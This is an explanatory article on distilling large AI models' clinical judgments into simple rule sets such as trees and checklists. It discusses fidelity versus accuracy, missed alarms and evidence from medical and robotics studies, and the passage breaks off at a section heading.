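# Distilling Large AI Models' Judgments into Simple Rules for Clinical Use

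## What does it mean to distil a model's judgment into simple rules?

Distilling a model's judgment into simple rules means training a short, readable rule set to reproduce a larger model's outputs, then using the rule set in that model's place. The larger model is called the teacher. The rule set, called the surrogate, is a small tree, list or score fitted to the teacher's outputs rather than to what happened to the patients. In a hospital, the teacher might be a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, usually a large language model (LLM). Developers could have it grade several thousand old emergency records as urgent or not urgent, fit a one-page tree to those grades, and use only the tree for later patients.

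Distilling models into simple rules is older than LLMs; researchers were extracting decision trees from neural networks by 1995. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), gives the task as a formula. Given a teacher model h, the developer searches a family of simple models for the surrogate g that minimises L(g, h) + λR(g). L measures how far g's outputs depart from h's, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much weight R gets. The formula doesn't include real outcomes, so if the teacher is wrong about some kind of patient, a surrogate that matches it perfectly will be wrong about the same patients.

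### The forms the rules take

A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, and the first one that fits the patient determines the predicted risk. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents one for the risk of stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient over 60 with one side of the body paralysed has a risk of 58.9%. If that rule doesn't apply, a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder has a risk of 47.8%. If neither applies, a patient who has had a mini-stroke has a risk of 23.8%. After two more conditions, the remaining patients have a risk of 4.6% if they are 70 or younger and 8.7% if they are older.

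A decision tree has a yes-or-no question at each fork and an answer at the end of each branch. *MedGuideX* (2026) writes recommendations from clinical guidelines in this form, with tests such as age ≥ 65 or eGFR < 30 (eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood). In an invented tree for a drug that the kidneys clear, the first question might be whether eGFR is below 30. If it is, the answer is "avoid". If not, the next question is whether the patient is 65 or older, and the answer is "half dose" for those who are and "full dose" for those who aren't. The path a patient takes through the tree is the reason for the answer. Letham and colleagues point out that any tree can be turned into a list, and that a list is a tree that branches on one side only.

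In a points score, by contrast, every condition counts and the order does not matter. CHADS₂, a widely used stroke-risk score, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. An 80-year-old with diabetes scores 2. The simplest score is a checklist in which every item is worth one point. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a four-item checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, with two points as the threshold for high risk. One item is a lung-function reading (FEV₁) at or below 50% of the predicted value, and another is the same reading at or below 30%. A patient at 28% meets both, so that one measurement is enough to classify them as high risk.

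None of these examples is a surrogate. Letham and colleagues learned their list from what happened to 12,586 patients, experts designed CHADS₂ largely by rules of thumb, an LLM proposed the items of the cystic fibrosis checklist, and the tree imitates a guideline. A surrogate could look exactly the same. A doctor cannot tell from the printed rules where they came from, yet the evidence the doctor should ask for depends on their origin.

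### Three practices that are easily confused

Fitting a surrogate requires a teacher's answers to a set of cases. In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) describe the usual steps. They draw artificial cases at random from the range of possible inputs, run the teacher on each, and grow a tree on the inputs and answers. They note that the teacher can be an LLM, though theirs is a small conventional model suited to about a thousand records. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) uses an LLM as the teacher, but to supervise an automated system rather than patients. Its tree starts shallow and gains a new fork only when an LLM answer contradicts the rule that covers the case. A rule replaces the LLM for the cases it covers once the LLM has confirmed it in more than one episode. The LLM still handles cases that no trusted rule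 covers.

An LLM can also draft the rules itself from its general medical knowledge and perhaps some summary statistics, and developers may then test the draft on patient data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, have an LLM write a rule program and revise it in small edits using reports of its errors. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let an LLM propose candidate items, which ordinary code keeps or discards according to how well they predict outcomes. Neither method has a set of teacher's verdicts for the rules to match, so developers cannot measure the rules' agreement with a teacher. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) describes "distilling" an LLM's knowledge into decision trees, but its method also collects rules that the LLM generates, then arranges them statistically. The paper warns that the trees can still inherit the LLM's biases, so drafting rules this way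 does not make them safer.

In the remaining practice, an LLM still reads each case, but fixed rules make the decision. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) used an LLM to mark each relevant fact in an emergency note as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated established scores such as HEART, which grades chest pain as low risk at 0 to 3 points, moderate at 4 to 6 and high from 7. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to telephone triage, the sorting of callers by urgency. Its LLM picks one of 314 nursing guidelines and answers the guideline's questions from the caller's intake note. The questions run from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the advice. Neither system distils a model's judgment, because people wrote both the scores and the guidelines.

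A result from one practice is therefore weak evidence about another. Janiszewski and colleagues report that their system chose the right level of care in 95% of 566 synthetic cases, against 47% for the same LLM asked directly. The system's rules were the nurses' own guidelines, and the cases had been written to test particular questions in those guidelines. Accuracy fell to 41% and 58% on two outside sets of cases, which clinical experts judged to have too little detail. The result supports giving an LLM a good guideline to follow, but it is not evidence about rules fitted to an LLM's verdicts, so it doesn't show that such rules can beat the LLM.

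### Why hospitals want rules

The most obvious advantage of simple rules is that clinicians can use them without running a model. The method of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues needs computing power only to build a checklist. A clinician then ticks a few items and counts them, so no one has to keep a server running or maintain a model. Letham and colleagues make the same point about older scores, which a doctor can work out by hand during a visit. Surrogates and LLM-written rules share this advantage, but a system in which an LLM reads the notes still needs a model for every patient, although Vera Zúñiga found that a small one running on a laptop could do the reading.

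Rules are also repeatable. When Janiszewski and colleagues gave an LLM the same 50 cases ten times, its answer changed at least once on 20% of them. When the guideline determined the advice, the figure was 6%. The remaining variation came from how the LLM read the cases, because the rule for turning answers into advice never varied. A decision tree that takes typed-in values would have no such variation. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and the unaided LLM was wrong on all ten runs for 12 of the 50 cases.

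Simple rules are also easier to inspect. A committee can read every threshold in a one-page tree, object to one, and see exactly which patients a change would affect. Xu and colleagues keep each valid version of their rules so that reviewers can trace how the logic developed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error, since its reasons may differ from the teacher's. The objection is strong when the teacher is still used to make the decisions and the surrogate only to explain them, but if the surrogate is used to make the decisions, its printed rules are the actual reasons for them. The committee still can't tell from the rules alone which of the teacher's judgments were lost in distillation.

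Clinicians seem to like checklists that give one point per item. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed 18 clinicians from six countries pairs of scores and told them to assume that both predicted equally well. In 81% of the comparisons, the clinicians said they would rather deploy the checklist than a score with larger or negative weights. A hospital has to check whether the scores do perform equally well.

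### Fidelity, accuracy and the alarms that go missing

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's output matches the teacher's on the same cases. For yes-or-no outputs, it is the fraction of cases where the two match. Accuracy is how often an output matches the truth, such as whether the patient died. Safety-relevant behaviour means the outputs whose loss could harm someone: raising an alarm, sending a case to a human, declining to decide, and treating groups of people alike.

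A fidelity of about 90% is ordinary. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports 90.0% on critical care data and 89.7% on HIV data for trees that summarise a deep neural network. The paper describes a perfect match as undesirable because the network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult examples. This makes sense while the network still makes the predictions, but if a tree replaces it, the network's better judgment on those examples is lost.

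Suppose a teacher reviews 1,000 patients and flags 50 as urgent. The surrogate misses 20 of those 50 and flags 10 others, so it disagrees with the teacher on 30 patients.

| | Teacher: urgent | Teacher: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: urgent | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Surrogate: not urgent | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The teacher and the surrogate agree on 30 + 940 = 970 of the 1,000 patients, so fidelity is 97%. Yet the surrogate flags only 30 of the 50 patients the teacher flagged, or 60%. A rule that flagged nobody would agree with the teacher on the 950 patients the teacher did not flag, giving a fidelity of 95%, only two percentage points below the surrogate's.

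Overall fidelity is an average of two rates, agreement on the teacher's alarms and agreement on all other patients, each weighted by its share of patients. Here that is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 98.9% = 97%. When alarms make up 5% of cases, missing all of them lowers fidelity by at most five percentage points, and by less when emergencies are rarer. Overall fidelity also doesn't show how many errors are missed alarms and how many are extra flags. If the surrogate had missed 10 patients and added 20 extra flags, fidelity would still be 97%, but the surrogate would reproduce 80% of the alarms instead of 60%. *DeforestVis* (2023), which describes a tool for building surrogates, warns that overall measures of fidelity can be inadequate when one class is rare or one kind of error is more serious than another.

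Diagnostic testing has long had the same problem, because often a new test can be compared only with an older, imperfect one. A surrogate is in much the same position relative to its teacher, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not writing about surrogates in its guidance on such tests. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages using overall agreement on its own. In one of its examples, two new tests each agree with the old one on 96.5% of 572 people, but the first detects 40 of the old test's 59 positives, or 67.8%, while the second detects 40 of 41. The FDA asks for separate agreement on positives and on negatives, with the raw counts and a margin of error. For the surrogate above, that means reporting that it kept 30 of 50 alarms, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 72%, which is wide because there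 are only 50 alarms.

Agreement also depends on the mix of patients. In another of the agency's examples, two tests behave exactly as before among sick people and among healthy people, but the study includes four times as many healthy people. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, while agreement on positives falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. Similarly, a surrogate moved from an emergency department to a clinic with a lower proportion of sick patients could show higher overall agreement while reproducing a smaller share of the teacher model's alarms.

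None of these figures shows whether the model or the surrogate was right. Two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the agency's main example, they agree on 211 of 220 people and are both wrong about 7 of those 211. When they disagree, either could be right. The surrogate has improved on its teacher if most of the 20 lost alarms were false, but if the alarms were real, it has under-triaged 20 patients, meaning it placed them in a lower-risk category than their true one. Only the patients' outcomes can show which happened, so a hospital needs to know the surrogate's accuracy as well as its fidelity, especially for urgent cases. It also needs both figures for each group of patients, since a surrogate may follow its teacher more closely for some groups than for others.

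Alarms are visible in a two-by-two table, but a teacher that sometimes answers "ask a doctor" has a third kind of output, which a yes-or-no tree cannot represent. If developers drop those cases before computing fidelity, the score does not fall, even though the surrogate has lost the behaviour entirely. The FDA warns against discarding unclear test results for a similar reason. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* keeps a version of this behaviour by passing untrusted cases back to the LLM, but a hospital that did the same would still need the LLM and the server.

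## How is a surrogate fitted, and how closely does it match in medicine?

To fit a surrogate, developers choose or generate cases, collect the teacher's answer to each, grow a decision tree on those answers, limit the tree to a readable size, and compare it with the teacher on cases not used in the fitting. These steps have changed little since the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik described the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their teachers were small neural networks, but TREPAN needs only a teacher's outputs, so developers could use the same procedure on an LLM.

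### From patient records to a tree

TREPAN begins with the network's own training records and replaces the outcome in each one with the network's verdict.

A tree algorithm chooses the question at each fork by trying each feature and threshold and keeping the one that best separates the teacher's verdicts. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. Suppose the teacher rates 300 of 1,000 cases as high risk. The impurity is 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42. A split at age 60 puts 400 cases on the older side, 260 of them high risk, and 600 on the younger side, 40 of them high risk. The two sides have impurities of 0.455 and 0.124. Their average, weighted by size, is 0.257, so the split lowers impurity by 0.163. If no other split lowers it more, age 60 becomes the fork, and the algorithm repeats the search on each side.

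TREPAN uses a related measure, and its forks can also be small checklists, such as "at least two of these three findings". It builds each checklist by starting with the best single question and adding conditions as long as they improve the separation.

The order in which TREPAN grows its branches affects which patients the finished tree handles well. It always expands the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree matches the teacher. This raises overall fidelity quickly but tends to leave rare types of patient until last. If 40% of cases reach a branch and the tree already matches the teacher on 95% of them, the branch scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A branch with 2% of the cases and only 60% agreement scores 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. TREPAN therefore expands the larger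 branch first, and the tree may reach its size limit before the smaller one is expanded.

Craven and Shavlik set that limit at 15 forks. TREPAN also ends a branch when there is enough evidence that at least 95% of the cases reaching it get the same verdict. This setting is dangerous for rare alarms. If a teacher raises an alarm for 3% of patients, a branch with an ordinary mix of patients already passes the 95% test, and the algorithm can label everyone in it "not urgent" and stop. Developers who want to keep such alarms need a stricter setting, or a fitting method that counts one lost alarm as several ordinary errors. Many other algorithms grow a large tree and then prune it, removing forks that don't improve agreement on a separate set of cases. Pruning can also lose rare alarms, because a fork that preserves them for a few patients barely changes the overall score.

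The last step is to measure fidelity on unseen cases. Craven and Shavlik divided their data into ten parts, fitted on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. On 303 records from a heart-disease data set, the trees agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. On three non-clinical tasks, agreement ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

In the heart-disease study, the network classified about 84.5% of patients correctly, TREPAN's trees about 81.8%, and trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the outcomes about 71.0%. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one is right, so these figures imply that only the network was right for roughly 4.3% of patients (about 13 of 303) and only the tree for about 1.6% (about 5). Copying the network lost some accuracy but still produced much more accurate trees than learning from the outcomes did. That comparison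 is with tree algorithms from the 1990s, and modern methods that learn directly from outcomes are stronger.

### Why developers query the teacher about invented patients

As an ordinary decision tree grows, each split leaves fewer training cases for choosing the next one. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) used 404 training patients, with 384 features each, for a model of diabetes risk. After four even splits, about 25 patients would remain in each branch, too few for choosing among hundreds of possible questions. If developers have a teacher model, they can generate as many artificial patients as they like and have the teacher label them. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial combined, to choose each split.

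Bastani and colleagues first model the real patients as a mixture of bell curves, with each curve roughly describing a cluster of similar people. When their algorithm reaches a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, for example, it draws new cases only from the part of the mixture that meets both conditions. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole population and discards every case that doesn't belong in the branch, so few remain deep in the tree.

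For yes-or-no models, Bastani and colleagues report fidelity as an F1 score, which leaves out the cases that both teacher and tree classify as negative. It combines the share of the teacher's alarms that the tree reproduces with the share of the tree's alarms that match the teacher's. The surrogate in the earlier example had 97% fidelity, but it reproduced only 30 of the teacher's 50 alarms and added 10 others, so its F1 score is 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 20 + 10) = 0.67.

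On prostate cancer data from 97 patients, their tree scored 0.900 for how closely it matched a random forest (a model that combines many trees), while CART, a standard tree algorithm, scored 0.818. On breast cancer data from 569 patients, the scores were 0.957 and 0.945. Across their six medical comparisons, the advantage over CART ranged from 0.003 to 0.082. It was largest on the prostate data, which had the fewest real cases.

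More queries also make the tree more stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the forks were identical with 2,000 invented cases per fork, and 67% with 20,000, so about a third still depended on which cases were drawn. They prove that the tree settles into a fixed form as the number of cases grows. That form is the best tree that fork-by-fork fitting can build, but its answers can still differ from the teacher's. Lu and Lee point out that a small shift in the top fork changes the cases available to every fork below it. To counter this, they fit each of the main forks about 100 times on fresh cases and keep the most frequent result.

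Invented patients can also mislead. TREPAN draws each feature separately from that feature's own distribution. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have diabetes and 10% take insulin, all of them diabetic. Drawing the two features separately produces a set of invented patients in which 8% take insulin without having diabetes and only 2% have both, when the true share is 10%. The teacher will label even the patients unlike any in the hospital, and the tree may use some of its few forks on them. The clusters that Bastani and colleagues use reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the features are still independent within each cluster.

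Lu and Lee sample evenly across the whole range of each feature, which they recommend for problems with fewer than about 20 continuous variables. In their house-price example, one tree had two branches that no real house reached, and another had a branch that applied to 1.2% of houses. They advise checking what share of real records reaches each branch before relying on its rule. When the teacher is an LLM, developers also have to turn each invented set of values into a patient description that the LLM can read. If the description contradicts itself, the LLM may respond to the contradiction, and its answer may show little about how it judges illness.

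For these reasons, developers should measure fidelity on real records, preferably from the hospital that will use the tree. Bastani and colleagues found that two healthcare providers recorded high cholesterol differently. At one, 30% of patients had the code for an unspecified type and 2% had the code for a mixed type. At the other, 18% had the unspecified code and 19% had the mixed code. A tree that splits on the unspecified code would miss many patients with high cholesterol at the second provider, even if it had matched its teacher closely at the first.

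The diabetes tree inherited a mistake from the random forest, where nobody could have read it. The tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who read the tree knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that people with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. The data supported this, as patients in this group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital using the tree would have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. The forest was also a poor model to copy, with an F1 score of 0.24 against real diagnoses.

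Readability depends on the form of the rules as well as their length. In the same study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about the diabetes tree and a shorter rule list. When asked which parts of the rules mattered for a particular kind of patient, 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the list, which required them to keep track of all the earlier "else if" conditions. The study included no clinicians, who might do better or worse.

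### Fitting to probabilities instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how close the teacher's predicted risk was to the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, patients with predicted risks of 3% and 45% are both labeled "no", and separating them does not improve the tree's fit to those labels. Developers can instead fit the tree to the predicted probabilities, often called soft labels. Each split then groups patients with similar predicted risks, and each leaf gives the average predicted risk of its patients.

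Whether a tree is fitted to verdicts or probabilities matters most when the tree is too small to separate everyone. Suppose ten patients end up in the same leaf, four with a predicted risk of 90% and six with 20%. A tree fitted to verdicts would label the leaf "no" by majority and lose all four alarms. A tree fitted to probabilities would give the leaf a risk of (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 48%. A 50% threshold would still lose the four alarms, but the hospital could see that the group is borderline. Lowering the threshold to 40% would restore the four alarms and add six more.

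Che, Purushotham and colleagues were early to apply this approach to intensive care, in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015). They trained deep networks on the records of 398 children, then fitted gradient-boosted trees to the networks' scores. In a later version of the work, *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, Che, Purushotham and Liu report that the boosted trees outperformed existing methods at predicting deaths and ventilator-free days in children with acute lung injury.

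That result measures accuracy, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many of the network's warnings the trees reproduced. Boosted trees are also impractical as a bedside rule, because they add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and no clinician could do this by hand. The study is good evidence that a teacher's scores contain useful information about patients, but weaker evidence that a one-page tree can hold that information.

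Probabilities may be harder to get when the teacher is an LLM. Developers can ask the LLM for a probability, or give it the same case many times and record how often it answers "urgent". The second method also shows how consistent the LLM is. If its answer to the same case changes between runs, that limits fidelity, because a fixed tree cannot match both answers. It would therefore be useful to report how often the LLM agrees with itself alongside how often the tree agrees with the LLM.

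### Growing the tree while the LLM is still in use

The methods described so far build the tree once and then stop using the teacher model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, from October 2026, keeps the LLM available while the tree grows. The paper is about simulated warehouse robots, not medicine. When a robot gets stuck behind an obstacle, the system has to decide whether to plan a new route, wait, or call a human.

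Every two seconds, the software records the robot's situation in about forty fields and reduces them to thirteen features, such as whether the robot has been stationary for at least four seconds. It consults the LLM, GPT-6 Luna, only when no trusted rule covers the situation, and it trusts a rule only after the LLM has given the same answer in two separate episodes. When an answer contradicts a rule, the software adds a condition at the first feature on which the two situations differ. After three contradictions, it stops trusting that part of the tree of rules and refers those cases to the LLM again.

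The robots trained on 200 warehouse layouts. The system consulted the LLM 1.8 times per layout over the first 25 and only 0.1 times over the last 25. The researchers then froze the tree and ran it without the LLM on 20 new layouts where the robot's own controller always failed. Over three runs, the tree handled an average of 18.3 layouts correctly, compared with 16.3 when the LLM decided every case and 18 for rules the researchers wrote by hand. The tree may have done better than the LLM partly because its decisions took effect one control cycle after the report, while the LLM's took about eight.

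A rule could be confirmed repeatedly and still be bad. The LLM consistently advised waiting whenever a pedestrian was in the way, and the advice looked successful because pedestrians usually move on. With trees that kept this rule, the robot waited about 500 times per run, compared with 148 for the hand-written rules, and failed when the obstacle never moved. The researchers caught the problem by rerunning each episode in the simulator without the robot's intervention. The software retired the rule after ten of the waits had proved unnecessary or harmful. When the researchers later drove the robot through the same layouts repeatedly, the software sometimes relearned the retired rule from the LLM.

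A hospital could copy the confirmation step but not the reruns. A rule such as "keep the patient in overnight" would look successful for the same reason as the waiting rule, since most patients who stay overnight are fine in the morning. The hospital can't replay the night with the patient at home, so to find out whether the rule was needed, it would have to compare similar patients who did and didn't stay.

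The frozen tree also defaulted to doing nothing when no rule covered a situation, which happened in about 1% of its decisions on the 20 new layouts. This weakness matters more in medicine than in a warehouse, because the uncovered cases would be the unusual patients, and the safer default is to call a doctor. The reported totals also count a layout as correct whether the robot reached its goal or rightly asked for help, so they do not show how many necessary calls for help the tree failed to make.

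### How closely surrogates have matched in medical studies

The most detailed recent figures come from Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*. HFpEF is a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps a normal share of its blood with each beat. Trials of drugs for it have mostly found no average benefit, and the researchers wanted to know whether some patients benefit while others are harmed. Using data from four trials, they built a model for each drug that predicts how much better a patient would do on the drug than on a placebo. Each model is a weighted sum of dozens of patient characteristics, not an LLM.

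They then fitted a small tree to each model's predictions. Each tree sorts patients into at most eight leaves, using at most three questions per patient, and each leaf must contain at least 5% of the patients. Santana and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the tree reproduces. They also report the percentage of patients whom the tree and the model place in the same half, "high benefit" or "low benefit". The table also gives the number of patients on whom the tree and the model disagree, calculated from those percentages, and the model's own R² for predicting real outcomes in patients left out of the fitting.

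| Drug | Patients | Tree's R² against the model | Same half | Patients in opposite halves | Model's R² against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | 1,536 | 0.67 | 78.8% | about 326 | 0.27 |
| Isosorbide mononitrate | 215 | 0.64 | 82.3% | about 38 | 0.06 |
| Inorganic nitrite | 196 | 0.59 | 77.6% | about 44 | 0.07 |
| Sildenafil | 191 | 0.54 | 80.6% | about 37 | 0.07 |

The trees fail to reproduce between a third and nearly half of the variation in the models' predictions. They put about one patient in five in the opposite half from the model, so a doctor who followed the tree would give that patient the reverse of the model's advice. Because the models divide patients at the median, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, which makes agreement of around 80% less impressive than it sounds.

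How much harm this would do depends on which patients the trees get wrong. Many of them may be close to the median, where the model's predictions didn't point strongly either way, but the agreement figures don't show how many. Errors could matter considerably for spironolactone. In the half predicted to benefit, patients on the drug improved by 2.4 points more than those on placebo on a quality-of-life questionnaire where 5 points is a meaningful change. In the other half, patients on the drug did 4.8 points worse than those on placebo. Santana and colleagues tested this difference for the model's two groups but reported only fidelity for the trees, so it is unknown whether a doctor using the tree would see the same difference.

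The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers fitted each tree to all the patients with a prediction and describe no separate test group. The sildenafil result, for example, covers all 191 patients in that analysis. Three of the four teachers also explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in real outcomes, so even a tree that copied one of them perfectly would be a poor guide to treatment.

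The spironolactone tree shows how a short tree can leave out an exception. In the model, very poor kidney function (a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min) is one of the strongest influences, and it raises the predicted benefit. The tree checks for diabetes, then for diabetes tablets, then for a creatinine clearance at or below 71.9. Patients who meet all three conditions get the worst prediction of any leaf. A patient in that leaf with a clearance of 25 gets the same prediction as everyone else in it, although the model would have adjusted that patient's prediction upwards. The adjustment might not have changed the final advice, but the tree can't make it because it doesn't split this group any further. The 5% minimum has a similar effect. In this trial, no group smaller than 77 patients can have its own leaf, however much the model's predictions for that group differ from those for other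 patients.

The article's text gives fluid retention as the first question in the sildenafil tree, but the diagram's caption gives diabetes. A hospital that wanted to use the tree would have to check with the researchers which is right.

Santana and colleagues say the trees are meant to approximate the models, not replace them, though they also describe the rules as applicable at the bedside. The fidelity figures support approximation better than bedside use. They are also limited evidence of how closely a tree would match an LLM. A tree with eight leaves can't easily express a sum of dozens of small effects, and an LLM's verdict that a patient is urgent may depend on fewer findings, which might make it easier to match. But an LLM can also draw on anything in a patient's notes, including information that no tree has as an input.

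Breast cancer screening offers a much larger comparison. Mirai is a deep-learning model that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) noticed that when they replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai predicted a low risk even for women with visible lesions. Mirai evidently relied on differences between the two breasts. They built a simpler model, *AsymMirai*, that scores only those differences and marks the largest one on the image.

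AsymMirai is a looser stand-in than a tree. It keeps the part of Mirai's neural network that processes the images and simplifies only what comes after, so no one could apply it by hand. The article's main text doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained it on Mirai's scores or on cancer diagnoses, and only training on Mirai's scores would make it a surrogate in the strict sense.

Donnelly and colleagues compared AsymMirai with Mirai on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 women. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random woman who develops cancer above a random woman who doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai scored 0.79 and Mirai 0.84. For cancer within five years, they scored 0.66 and 0.71. Both models were less accurate for African American women than for white women. Whether AsymMirai matches Mirai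 equally well in each group is a separate question.

Similar accuracy is not evidence of high fidelity. AsymMirai's loss of accuracy was only 0.05, but its scores had a correlation of only about 0.7 with Mirai's, so their scores often differed for individual women. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, fewer than half of the women in Mirai's top tenth would also be in AsymMirai's. A clinic that offered extra scans to the top tenth would then invite a largely different group of women after switching models.

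Unlike Mirai, AsymMirai marks the tissue behind each score, so the researchers could check whether it marked the same place in successive years. In 183 women for whom it did and who had enough follow-up, its three-year AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 overall. The group is small and the result needs confirmation elsewhere, but it suggests that a readable model can sometimes indicate which of its predictions are more reliable. The marks also revealed errors. AsymMirai gave one woman with breast implants a moderate risk score because one of her images had left out the implant, while Mirai correctly rated her risk as low.

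None of these medical teachers is an LLM. No known study fits a tree to a frontier LLM's clinical judgments and reports how many of the LLM's alarms the tree misses. If the tree keeps 95% of the alarms, researchers would need about 450 alarms to estimate that rate to within two percentage points either way. If the LLM flags 5% of patients, that means about 9,000 test records. The LLM's answers need not be the main expense. In the warehouse study, the 73 to 81 calls for a run of 200 layouts cost less than two US cents in total. A frontier model reading long hospital notes would cost far more per case, but 9,000 cases is a modest number. The researchers would also need the patients' outcomes to tell which of the missed alarms were real.

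## Can a frontier model write good clinical rules itself?

An LLM can write readable clinical rules within minutes, but in studies so far the rules predicted reasonably well only when developers tested them against patient records and discarded or revised those that failed. LLM-written rules don't copy a teacher model's judgments, so researchers measure their accuracy on real outcomes or, without outcome data, their agreement with clinician-written rules.

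### Rules written without patient records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, clinicians at Alfred Health in Melbourne wrote rules for triaging infected patients, which two hospitals then used. Patients reported their symptoms and vital signs several times a day. The rules rated each report red for high risk, green for low risk, or "uncertain" if information was missing. All other reports stayed amber.

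In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could have written the clinicians' rules. They ran LLM-written rule sets on 3,277 reports from 109 patients and counted how often each set gave the same level as the clinicians' rules. This measures agreement, so it doesn't show which rules were right about a patient.

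The researchers first asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for COVID-19 monitoring rules without saying what information the hospital recorded. Most of the prompts produced public-health rules about masks, curfews, intensive care occupancy and the like. A more detailed prompt, which named the triage levels and gave an example from bank fraud, produced triage rules. However, only 6 of the 20 rule sets from that prompt used information that the hospital had, and those 6 agreed with the clinicians' rules on 1.7% to 26.4% of reports.

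The researchers then listed the hospital's variables in the prompt. They ran eight models ten times with each of six prompt styles, producing 480 rule sets. The table gives each model's averages for its worst and best prompt styles.

| Model | Lowest average agreement | Highest average agreement | Median number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.4% | 65.7% | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 43.2% | 53.2% | 4 |
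| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 58.2% | 4 |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 70.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.9% | 66.6% | 7 |
| o1-mini | 44.7% | 62.9% | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 36.3% | 81.7% | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.4% | 70.9% | 27 |

The clinicians' set had 41 rules. Longer rule sets did not necessarily agree with it more often. Grok-4 had the highest average agreement, and its sets had a median of six rules. Grok-4's best prompt asked first for a clinical protocol, then for daily monitoring rules, and finally for code. The same approach gave the highest average for five of the eight models.

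Single runs varied far more than the averages, from 1.3% to 89.5%. With the stepwise prompt, GPT-3.5 produced one rule set that agreed with the clinicians' rules on 86.4% of reports and another that agreed on only 15.2%. A developer who ran the prompt once could have gotten either, and both would have looked like plausible code.

Sivasothy and colleagues do not break the agreement down by triage level, so their figures don't show how many red cases the LLM rules missed. They inspected 70 of the rule sets by hand and found that green was usually clear, but the boundaries between moderate and severe risk were not. Some rule sets never used "uncertain" for incomplete reports, while others made it the default instead of amber, which was the clinicians' default.

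A wrong default can lower agreement sharply because it applies to every report that no other rule covers. It probably doesn't fully explain the lowest average, 31.6%, which came from telling Gemini to act as a clinician. If all ten of those rule sets had given every report the same level, their scores would have been identical, but the standard deviation appears to be 19 percentage points (the article prints 0.19%). A few rule sets may have given every report the same level. Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet each had a run that scored exactly 11.90%, which would happen if both rule sets put every report at the same level, though it could be a coincidence.

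These models date from 2022 (GPT-3.5) to mid-2025 (the newest two), so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do. The ethics approval also did not allow patient data in the prompts, so none of the models could check a rule against real patients. A newer model under the same restriction might write better rules, but the hospital would still have to test them to find out.

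Developers can also have an LLM turn a published guideline into a tree, as in MedGuideX. A reviewer can then check each fork against its source passage, which is much easier than judging a rule drawn from an LLM's general knowledge. Sivasothy and colleagues point out that this works only for conditions with established guidance, which COVID-19 lacked at first, and that guidelines differ between organisations and go out of date. Even when a tree matches its guideline, only patient data can show whether the guideline suits the hospital's patients.

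### Rules from a single prompt

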